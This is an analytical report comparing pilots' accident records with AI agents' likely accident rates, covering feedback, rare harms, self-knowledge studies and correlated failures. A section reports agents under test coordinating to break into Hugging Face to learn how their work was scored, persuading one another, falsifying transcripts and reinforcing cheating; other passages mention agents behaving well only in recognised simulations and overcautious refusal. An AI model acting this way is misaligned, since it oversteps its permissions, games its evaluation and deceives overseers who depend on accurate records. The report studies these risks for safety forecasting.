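| What does the performer lose by causing harm? | The expected loss exceeds the gain from a shortcut, counting only harm that someone detects | Pass for pilots; unknown for agents unless developers publish penalties and detection rates |
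| Will the performer decline a dangerous task? | It stops at a warning sign without a special reminder, and still finishes safe tasks | Possible for pilots; mostly a fail for the agents in the quitting study |

The pilot argument does not hold as a general claim about agents, so the fall in pilots' accident rate is not a reliable guide to how agents' accident rate will change.

The argument is stronger for an agent that follows a fixed procedure and has permission to do only what the procedure requires. Such an agent is in much the same position as the Helsinki drivers, and greater skill should usually reduce its accidents per task. An agent that manages a company's servers however it thinks best is closer to a driver on an open road.

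Developers can test an agent of the second kind directly. They can give successive versions the same simulated tasks, each with an optional shortcut that occasionally destroys data, and measure how often each version takes the shortcut and how much data it destroys. A newer version that takes the shortcut twice as often is safer on these tasks only if each use is less than half as likely to destroy data.

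## Testing feedback: how experts and agents learn from mistakes

A shortcut that destroys data once in every 1,000 uses works the other 999 times, so a person or agent who judges it only by results will usually conclude that it is safe. Experience makes pilots safer only if they find out which of their successes were lucky. A forecaster therefore needs to know what feedback pilots get and whether agents get anything similar.

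### When experience produces good judgement

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists with opposite views of experts, worked on this question together. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, usually after thinking of only one option. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do, but results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein reported that they had expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on most points.

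They set two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The environment must be regular enough that noticeable signs reliably come before the outcome, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, while a share price already reflects any public information that could predict it. A regular environment can still involve luck. A good poker player loses many sensible bets, but her skill improves her results over time.

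The second condition can fail even when the first holds. A commander who has fought house fires for decades may never have faced a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that competence depends on the task. He found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The first group mostly had more predictable problems and better feedback. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking the money customers owe but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are uneven in this way. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement develops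 only under particular conditions.

A pilot's skill may be uneven too. She sees the result of every landing within seconds, but if she cancels a flight because of doubtful weather, she never learns whether it would have crashed. A forecaster therefore can't assume that experience improves her landings and her weather decisions equally.

### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a New York doctor was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He diagnosed them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Robin Hogarth, who studied judgement, used this story to introduce *wicked* learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to *kind* ones, where it is accurate and plentiful.

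*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes kind from wicked environments by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error. The paper's example is an employer who uses a test to choose job applicants. The examples for agents in this table are hypothetical.

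| Mismatch | Employer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing from the learning setting | He never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | No deletion in training destroyed the only copy of a file |
| Some cases no longer occur | The strongest candidates have stopped applying, and he hasn't noticed | It trained on servers with and without nightly backups, but now works only on servers without them |
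| Something else changes the results | The people he hires do well because they get excellent mentors | A human reviewer quietly repairs its mistakes |
| The lesson has nothing to do with the outcome | He judges applicants by their looks | It treats politely worded requests as safe |

Missing cases are the hardest problem for forecasts of catastrophe. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Hogarth and colleagues point out that it is unclear how even an ideal reasoner should correct for cases it has never seen.

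### Avalanches

Skiing off marked runs is a wicked environment for learning about avalanches, because dangerous slopes usually don't slide. Blase Reardon, writing for Colorado's avalanche centre, notes that skiers rarely know how close they came to triggering a slope, so they can form habits based on luck. Suppose dangerous slopes slide on one crossing in 100. A skier who makes 20 such crossings each winter has an 82% chance of finishing the season without an avalanche. She has a 37% chance of making 100 crossings over five winters without one, which could convince her that her bad judgement is sound.

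In *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, McCammon (2004) describes the death of a friend, an experienced skier with avalanche training. The skier died on a popular route in an area he had visited less than a week before. New snow had since loaded the slope.

McCammon reviewed 715 recreational avalanche accidents in the United States from 1972 to 2003 and counted how many of seven obvious danger signs, such as fresh snow, recent avalanches nearby and an official warning, were present at each. Almost three-quarters of the accidents had at least three signs. In 82% of accidents, the victims were on an obvious or known avalanche path, and in 55%, forecasters had rated the regional hazard as considerable or worse.

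In the 484 avalanche accidents where McCammon could judge the party's training, about 43% of parties included someone with formal avalanche training. Parties with more training had not faced significantly fewer danger signs. Those with advanced training faced more signs on familiar slopes than on unfamiliar ones, and on familiar slopes they faced about as many as parties with little or no training. This is what we would expect if they had learned to trust a slope from earlier safe crossings, though only 56 of the accidents were on terrain McCammon could classify as unfamiliar.

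Trained parties also took more risk after meeting other people. Seeing others on a slope can be misleading feedback because it shows only that the slope hasn't slid yet.

Like GAO's comparison of pilots who had crashed, these figures can't show whether training prevents accidents, because every party in the data had an accident. Trained skiers could have far fewer accidents than others but face just as many danger signs in the ones they do have. McCammon calls his conclusions preliminary because accident records can reveal only correlations. Even so, his data include many cases in which people with the relevant training went ahead despite obvious danger signs, so knowing how to recognise a danger doesn't always lead people to avoid it.

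### How people learn from accidents

Pilots have several ways to learn about a danger before it kills them. Suppose a pilot without an instrument rating flies into a small cloud and comes out much closer to a hillside than she expected. She lands safely, so the flight counts as a success, but she saw the hill and knows what nearly happened. If the cloud had hidden the hill, she might have concluded that small clouds are harmless.

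One such event may frighten her enough to keep her well away from cloud for the rest of her career, even though nothing was damaged and nobody reprimanded her. Kahneman and Klein suggest that direct personal risk may be one reason the experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence.

She can then pass the lesson on. In Adams's (2006) study, *Developing Expertise in Avalanche Judgment and Decision Making*, the avalanche experts actively sought feedback and discussed their experiences with other practitioners. Apprentices can learn this way even from people who can't explain their skill. Nurses in one intensive care unit could recognise dangerous infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.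 One of the researchers and a new colleague then confirmed the signs with nurses at a second hospital and created a course for new nurses.

When a pilot dies flying into a hill, investigators can reconstruct the flight and publish what they find, so other pilots can learn from the accident. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, and the US Navy started a research programme on decisions under stress in response.

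Finally, regulators can turn the lesson into a rule. A pilot who has never had a fright or read an accident report still needs an instrument rating before she may fly in cloud. Recreational skiers have no equivalent. McCammon (*Beyond better decision making*, 2025) notes that they won't follow safety policies or accept fines for breaking rules, so educators can only give them knowledge and skills. Airline pilots' records therefore reflect the combined effect of experience and enforced rules. A forecaster who applies those records to AI agents assumes that rules are also enforced on the agents.

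### How agents learn from accidents

An agent that manages a company's servers may first learn about dangerous commands from text in its training data, such as engineers' accounts of deleting the wrong database, just as a student pilot learns from accident reports. The agent may then be able to explain the danger and still run the command, as some of the trained skiers went ahead despite the warning signs.

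An AI agent also learns from rewards during training. Suppose it deletes a folder without making a backup and nobody needed the files. A pilot might recognise a similar escape as a near miss, but training that rewards only outcomes scores the deletion as a success and makes the agent slightly more likely to do it again. Developers can fix this by penalising every deletion without a backup, whatever the result. However, they have to know in advance that a missing backup is a warning sign, whereas a pilot who narrowly misses a hill can see the danger for herself.

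Developers can also correct an agent's mistakes between versions. If users report lost data, for example, developers can find the cause in the agent's logs, add similar cases to its training and release a new version. Within a single task, the agent can learn from its *context*, the text available to it, including error messages and notes from earlier work. This needs no retraining, but the lesson is lost when the task ends unless the agent or its software saves it.

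| Human channel | Nearest equivalent for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Reward during training | A near miss counts as a success unless developers penalise the risky step |
| Fear | A large penalty | Developers must detect the danger before they can penalise it |
| Apprenticeship | Training text and examples | An agent can study far more cases, but may only learn to describe them |
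| Accident investigation | Logs and repeated tests | Developers can run the same situation thousands of times |
| Safety rules | Limits on permissions, corrections between versions | One correction can reach every copy |

Human experts learn from fear, which has no good counterpart in AI agents. A pilot frightened by a single near miss changes her habits even though no harm was done, while an agent trained only on outcomes gets no signal to change.

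Investigation and correction can work much better for agents than for human experts. Investigators can't rerun a fatal crash to see whether the pilot would have turned back if the hill had been more visible, but developers can give an agent the same task again and change one detail at a time. When regulators discover a new danger, thousands of pilots have to read about it, remember it and act on it, whereas a developer who corrects an agent can replace every copy in use. A bad correction is also more dangerous for agents, because it too reaches every copy.

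### Harms too rare to appear in training

A penalty works only if the harm occurs in training, and some harms are too rare for that to be likely. Suppose a particular harm happens once in every 10 million episodes, an episode being one attempt at a task, and developers train the agent for 1 million episodes. The chance that training contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 9.5%

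The agent would therefore never encounter the harm in about nine out of ten training runs. By the rule of three, developers would need about 30 million episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one case. A single case among so many episodes would probably change the agent's behaviour very little. Yet if users ran 10 million tasks a day, the harm would occur about once a day.

Most pilots never have such a rare accident either. A pilot who made 20,000 flights in her career would have a 0.2% chance of having an accident that happens once in 10 million flights. But if 20,000 pilots each made 500 flights a year, the profession would have about one such accident a year, and investigators could tell everyone about it. We should therefore compare the training run with the experience of a whole profession rather than that of one pilot.

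Once agents are in wide use, they also collectively have as much experience as a whole profession. Developers whose agents run 10 million tasks a day could discover a harm within days and correct every copy, faster than aviation could. This may be good enough for a lost folder, but it isn't for a catastrophe, because forecasters are worried about the first one.

### Practising on simulated accidents

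Developers could answer that they can stage rare harms in training instead of waiting for them to happen. Staging the harm in 1% of a million episodes would expose the agent to it about 10,000 times, compared with an expected 0.1 times by chance.

Simulation helps people learn. Hogarth and Soyer gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants' answers were then quite accurate. People also learn from events they only imagine. Kahneman and Klein think fire commanders draw on many fires they have pictured or talked about, as well as those they fought. They also recommend Klein's *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member writes down reasons why. Developers could use this exercise to decide which accidents to simulate.

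However, Hogarth and Soyer's participants answered questions about the same processes they had watched. Their success is evidence that people can learn from a simulation, but not that they would apply the lesson to a different problem. An agent might learn to make a backup before deleting a database but still send a confidential file without checking the recipient. It might also learn to recognise simulations, for instance by their invented company names, and be careful only in them.

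Too many staged accidents could instead make an agent too cautious. People who avoid anything that once went badly never discover that it is usually safe, which researchers call the *hot stove effect*. An agent that met a disaster in every tenth training task might refuse ordinary work, and if it always stopped, it would get no evidence that stopping was unnecessary.

Developers can test whether an agent's caution carries over to new types of accident by leaving one type out of training. They could train the agent on simulated accidents with databases and files, then give it payment tasks that contain similar dangers and look like its everyday work. If it has fewer database accidents than before training but just as many payment accidents, its caution hasn't carried over. A forecaster should then lower accident estimates only for the types that developers thought to simulate.

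### Whether language models know what they can do

An agent that has never encountered a particular disaster could still avoid it by recognising that a task is beyond its ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families can predict their own success.

In the first experiment, each model estimated how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks and, separately, attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the less capable ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

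The second experiment made failure costly. Each model received nine offers of work in a row and could accept or decline each. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences and chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per offer. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and its earlier results stayed in its context.

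Only some models learned from this. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting roughly half the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also improved substantially, but every model remained overconfident after repeated failures.

The models that improved did so mainly by declining more jobs, and only slightly by getting better at telling which jobs they could do. All the models were risk-averse, meaning that they turned down some bets that were favourable by their own estimates, so a small loss of confidence could have a large effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a typical job, and accepts only jobs for which it estimates at least a 75% chance. If failures lower its typical estimate from 80% to 70%, it will start declining most jobs, even though it is still overconfident.

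Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the main fault was in those probabilities. Most models became less risk-averse after losing more than $2, which would be worrying in an agent trying to repair its own mistake. But the researchers instructed the models to decline any job they weren't confident about and to take note of past failures, which may explain some of their caution. The models' reluctance to lose money is also only weak evidence that they would be reluctant to harm others.

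For the third experiment, the researchers gave ten models 499 longer tasks that involved fixing faults in real software. A model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gathered information about a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

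More capable models therefore weren't consistently better at judging their own abilities. They tended to learn more from failure in the second experiment, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. These results are a reason not to assume that a more capable agent will know its limits better, but they don't show that agents are worse than people at this. The researchers had no human results on the same tasks, and they cite a study in which language models judged their own answers to trivia questions about as well as people did, or better.

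The second experiment was also a kind environment, because the models received a clear verdict immediately after each job and half the jobs were too hard for them. Even so, some models hardly changed. An agent whose unsafe shortcut works 999 times in 1,000 gets much less useful feedback. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Barkan and colleagues warn that models' self-knowledge could improve quickly, so a forecaster should repeat the experiments on the agent she is asking about.

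### What the pilot argument scores on feedback

| Question | Pilots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Do reliable signs come before the harm? | Usually, as with bad weather or low fuel | Yes for familiar accidents, such as deleting data without a backup; unknown for new kinds |
| Does the learner find out about risks that ended well? | Partly, because some near misses go unnoticed | No under purely outcome-based training; yes if developers penalise the risky step |
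| Do lessons from rare disasters reach those who never had one? | Yes, through investigations and rules | Yes for accidents that developers know about and can simulate |
| Does feedback change behaviour on new tasks? | Often, though the skiers' accidents show that training can fail | Mixed in the programming experiments; unknown for caution learned in simulations |

The pilot argument is strongest for mistakes that are frequent and easy to notice. Agents get plenty of feedback on these, and developers can correct every copy of an agent, so such accidents could well decline faster than they do among pilots. The argument fails for rare harms whose near misses look like successes, unless developers detect and penalise the risky steps.

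Developers can test whether agents learn from near misses by staging some. An agent could run a risky command in a simulated task, do no damage, and then read a log entry showing that the only backup had failed the night before. If more capable versions check the backup before running the next such command, and less capable ones don't, the agents are learning from near misses as the pilot argument requires. Developers should repeat the test without the log entry, because in ordinary work an agent may not be told about a near miss.

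## Testing independence: whether agents fail together

A faulty correction can make every copy of an AI agent fail at once, but when one pilot misjudges a crosswind in Denver, a pilot landing in Boston that morning is no more likely to misjudge hers. Accident statistics mostly rely on this *independence*, meaning that one accident doesn't make another more or less likely. An insurer that covers 10,000 pilots, each with a 1% chance of an accident in a year, can expect about 100 accidents and be fairly confident that the number will fall between 80 and 120.

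Even among people, errors are only approximately independent. Pilots fly through the same storms and learn from the same manuals. If an airline's manual gives too low a landing speed for icy wings, the pilots who follow it most carefully will all make the same mistake. Standard procedures can therefore make pilots safer on average while giving them some errors in common. But pilots have also trained at different schools and flown different aircraft, so one may notice that the speed feels wrong. And they encounter ice on different days, which gives the airline a chance to correct the manual after the first accident.

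Copies of one AI model vary much less than human experts do. They share everything they learned in training, so they differ only in their tasks, the text they read and some randomness in how they choose each word. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) warns that one faulty update to a widely used model could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. Stein also expects agents to act more alike than the people they replace, because their training is similar, but describes the resulting risks to society as mostly theoretical so far. The study covers 177,436 tools published for agents and estimates their use from downloads. Tools that let an agent change something, such as editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

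### The effective number of agents

The correlation *r* measures how closely two agents' failures go together. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two agents always fail on the same days. Suppose each of *n* agents fails on a given day with probability *p*, and every pair has the same correlation. The share of agents that fail will vary from day to day, with a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

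If *r* is 0, the last factor is 1 and the formula gives the variance for *n* independent agents. If *r* is higher, the share varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent agents. Setting the two variances equal gives that number:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation | Effective number of 1,000 agents | Effective number of 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
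| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents' failures is too small to notice by watching two agents, but it makes the failure rate of 1,000 agents vary as much as that of 91 independent ones. Adding agents soon stops making the rate much steadier, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. If accidents among the insurer's pilots had a correlation of 0.01, its 10,000 customers would be equivalent to about 99 independent ones. The insurer would still expect 100 accidents a year, but the standard deviation would rise from 10 to 100, so a year with 300 accidents would no longer be astonishing.

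A developer can estimate *r* from daily failure counts. If 1,000 agents average one failure a day in total and fail independently, the counts should have a variance of about 1. A variance of about 11 would imply a correlation of 0.01. This works only if the causes of joint failure occurred during the period measured, and the most dangerous causes may be rare.

### Equal averages and different disasters

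Imagine two fleets of 1,000 agents, in which each agent fails on one day in 1,000. In the first fleet, all the failures are independent. In the second, half of each agent's failure rate comes from a shared trigger, such as a bad update, that stops every agent at once. The trigger therefore occurs on one day in 2,000. The chance that it occurs at least once in ten years, or 3,650 days, is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^3,650 ≈ 84%

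| | Independent fleet | Fleet with a shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Average on a day without the trigger | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected failures in ten years | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Chance of a day in ten years when all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 84% |

In the independent fleet, the chance that all 1,000 agents fail on a given day is 0.001 to the power of 1,000, or one in 10^3,000.

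The second fleet will probably look safer at first. It has an 83% chance of getting through its first year without the trigger. If it does, it will have about 180 failures, compared with about 365 for the independent fleet. Someone comparing the two records would conclude that the second fleet was twice as reliable, even though it is the one at risk of a total breakdown.

Whether failures do more harm when they happen together depends on the agents' task. If each failure only delays a report by an hour, the total delay is the same whether the failures happen together or separately. If the agents process hospitals' drug orders, staff can place the orders by hand when one hospital's agent fails, but there may not be enough people to do this for 1,000 hospitals on the same morning.

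The rule of three assumes independent trials. If 1,000 agents run for 100 days without a total breakdown, they have completed 100,000 agent-days, but the shared trigger has had only 100 days on which to occur. The upper limit on its daily probability is therefore 3 in 100, a thousand times higher than the limit calculated from agent-days.

The correlation in the second fleet is about 0.5, which gives an effective number of two, but this number doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be. A fleet with the same average failure rate and a correlation of 0.1 might have a trigger that stops all 1,000 agents about once in 27 years, or one that stops about 200 of them every 400 days. A forecaster needs to know how many agents each possible trigger would affect as well as how strongly the agents' failures correlate.

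These examples also show how the pilot argument can be right about the average accident rate but still mislead about catastrophes. A new version could halve each agent's failure rate, to one day in 2,000, but with every failure caused by a shared trigger. Accidents per task would fall by half, as the argument implies, while the chance of a total breakdown within ten years would rise from practically zero to 84%.

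### Whether different models make different mistakes

The simplest test of shared errors is to ask one model the same question many times. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) put nine multiple-choice questions to a version of GPT-4o, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. The passage that each question was about had been removed, so the model often had to guess. On three of the questions, it still chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

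A company could try to get more variety by running its agents on models from several developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models to find out whether this works. They mainly used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

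| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. On Helm, the researchers' equation predicts about 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 60% for two average models.

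The figures for random choice assume that every wrong option is equally tempting. Many questions have one wrong option that looks right to a careless reader, so the models would probably agree more often than these figures suggest even if they had nothing in common. People fall for such options too, which makes them a useful comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were.

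Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter of their rankings. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so only part of this overlap is error. But an applicant whom the models misjudge may not gain much by applying to a company that uses a different model.

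### Voting and checking

In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. Yet at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

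Manrique and colleagues say voting did not help because the models fail together, but another reason is that the vote counted weak models equally with strong ones. The vote still did better than a typical model. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 0.746, and voting reduced the error rate from about 25% to 16%. If 15 models of that average accuracy had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have reduced it to about 2%.

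The same problem affects a developer who uses one model to check another. Suppose an agent and its checker each fail to recognise one dangerous command in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance that both miss a command is

0.01² + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0011

That is about one in 900, or eleven times as often. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have chosen the same answer itself.

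Airlines also use a second pilot as a check, and two pilots who trained together may share a blind spot. A developer may be tempted to use a second copy of the agent as its checker because it is cheap and already available. A different company's model is probably better, but the leaderboard results are a reason not to treat the two models as independent.

### From test answers to accidents

Test answers differ from accidents in several ways, the first being that the test itself may be wrong. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. For six of these questions, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley thought such questions were exceptional, but they show that near-unanimous "errors" are worth checking.

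Some of the hardest questions on Colombian law had similar problems. A few depended on a document the researchers had not supplied, and one asked about a court ruling that came after the models' training. A model isn't to blame for not knowing what a missing document says, but a missing document could also cause real accidents. Agents at 1,000 companies might all lack the same new safety notice and carry on without asking for it. Their failures would be correlated even if an equally uninformed person would have done no better.

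The 60% from Helm also can't be used as *r* in the formula for the effective number. It is how often two models choose the same wrong answer *when both are wrong*, whereas *r* measures whether they are wrong at the same time. If two models each miss 10% of questions independently, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. Even if they choose the same wrong option on all of those, so that their agreement is 100%, their correlation is still 0.

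Test answers can show that many models tend to make the same mistake, which makes a second model a weak check on the first. They can't provide an accident rate, because an agent with a false belief about a command does no damage until a task calls for that command, and even then a permission limit or a human may stop it. Tests also give every model the same question, while agents at work meet different problems on different days, so two agents might share every false belief and never have an accident in the same year. To forecast a disaster involving many agents, we need to know what could present all of them with the same problem at once.

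### Bias and variance

Copies of a model share some of its errors but not all of them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error recurs each time it does the same task. They used a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how much its answers scatter around their own average.

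For example, a clinic needs 100 boxes of gloves. One agent always orders 110, and another orders 90 or 110 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 10² = 100, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

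They tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and faults in real software. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, more of the error came from variance. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. On science questions and software faults, longer attempts had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their success rates were similar.

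Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they may have learned what the target was sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

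Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion is about the type of failure, not how often it occurs. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and its successor has 10 and 20. Error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, rises from 40% to 67%, although total error falls from 100 to 30 and variance halves.

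The measurements are also imperfect evidence for the conclusion about goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias, but it may only have learned a false fact. A system pursuing a bad goal could try a different method each time and so look inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that they could measure bias only on tasks with a known right answer, which leaves out most open-ended goals. They also believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted, and they worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

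Their decomposition suggests a way to think about correlated failures, though they didn't study fleets of agents. Copies of a model share its bias, because bias depends on what the model does on average in a given situation. The errors from variance are independent if each copy makes its random choices separately. If 1,000 clinics used copies of the first agent, they would together order 10,000 boxes too many. With the second agent, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would typically be wrong by only about 316 boxes.

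One of the paper's experiments supports the arithmetic. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Accidents don't cancel out as orders for gloves do, because one company's safe database doesn't make up for another's lost one. But accidents that come from variance will usually be scattered over time, as pilots' accidents are.

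If most serious errors on long tasks came from variance, human accident statistics would be a better model for agents than the agents' common origin suggests. But agents could still fail together, which would make the statistics a worse model. A difficult situation that reaches many agents on the same day could make all of them more error-prone, even if each failed differently. Agents can also copy one another, so one agent's random choice can become a mistake they all make.

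### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

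The break-in was deliberate, so it isn't a clear example of an accident. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how a program would score their work, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Their behaviour was still far from independent, and the two reports describe several causes that the agents shared.

One was the set of tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein, a manager at the security company Huntress, said that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by assigning about 200 impossible tasks.

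The agents also had similar training and lacked the same protections. Most of the activity came from a single research model, and OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training then reinforced the cheating. After the incident, the company measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, neither of which the agents in July had.

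The behaviour then spread through messages. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because the action seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. But some agents left the board because they considered the activity unethical, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

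A high rate of joining doesn't prove that the agents persuaded one another. If copies of a model would attack 90% of the time when they saw the opportunity, we would expect about the same result without any messages. The agent that resumed after the go-ahead is better evidence of influence, but it is one case. The 90% also applies only to agents that had already been on the board for some hours. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. The rest may have behaved well or may never have found the board.

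Cooperation can also make a joint failure worse than the sum of separate ones. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The formula for the effective number describes only how much the number of failures varies, so it leaves out any extra damage that 700 agents might do by acting together rather than separately.

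The incident fits poorly with the picture of capable AI as a "hot mess", because hundreds of agents pursued a consistent aim for days, even if they sometimes got in one another's way. It does fit the exception Hägele and colleagues allowed for, in which training rewards the wrong thing. One incident can't establish which kind of failure is more common, but it shows that agents' failures aren't always scattered and inconsistent.

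The investigation itself had an independence problem. The three researchers had six days to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed no case of the model lying but were not confident they would have detected one. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The evidence for the main events doesn't depend on the model's honesty alone, because Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion independently. Finer details, such as the 90%, are less certain.

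### Testing for shared triggers

An agent's ordinary accident record may contain no evidence about a trigger that occurs once in several years, so developers have to look for triggers directly. They can list events that could affect every copy at once, such as an update, a supplier's outage, a change to a popular website or an unusual date. They can then simulate each event for many copies and count how many fail.

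Running the test twice, once with the copies working alone and once with them able to exchange messages, would separate the two explanations of the Hugging Face figures. If 5% do something dangerous alone and 60% do when they can exchange messages, the messages are the main problem, and isolating the agents better should help. If 60% do even when alone, isolation would prevent cooperation but still leave hundreds of agents making the same choice separately.

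Developers can also limit how many agents a trigger reaches. If they give an update to 50 agents a week before the other 950, a fault that appears within days will stop at most 50 agents. This doesn't help if a fault stays hidden until a particular date, when all 1,000 would fail together. Running half the fleet on another company's model might protect that half, but only if the second model lacks the same fault. Shared faults are also possible in driverless taxis that run the same software, and even in programs that separate teams wrote independently.

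A forecaster can then estimate the rate of separate accidents and multiply it by the number of tasks. For shared failures, she can estimate the chance per day of each trigger and the number of agents it would affect. Doubling the fleet doubles the expected number of separate accidents. It doesn't make a shared trigger, such as a bad update, more likely, but it doubles the number of agents that fail when one occurs.

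## Driverless cars: the case where human accident data have been used

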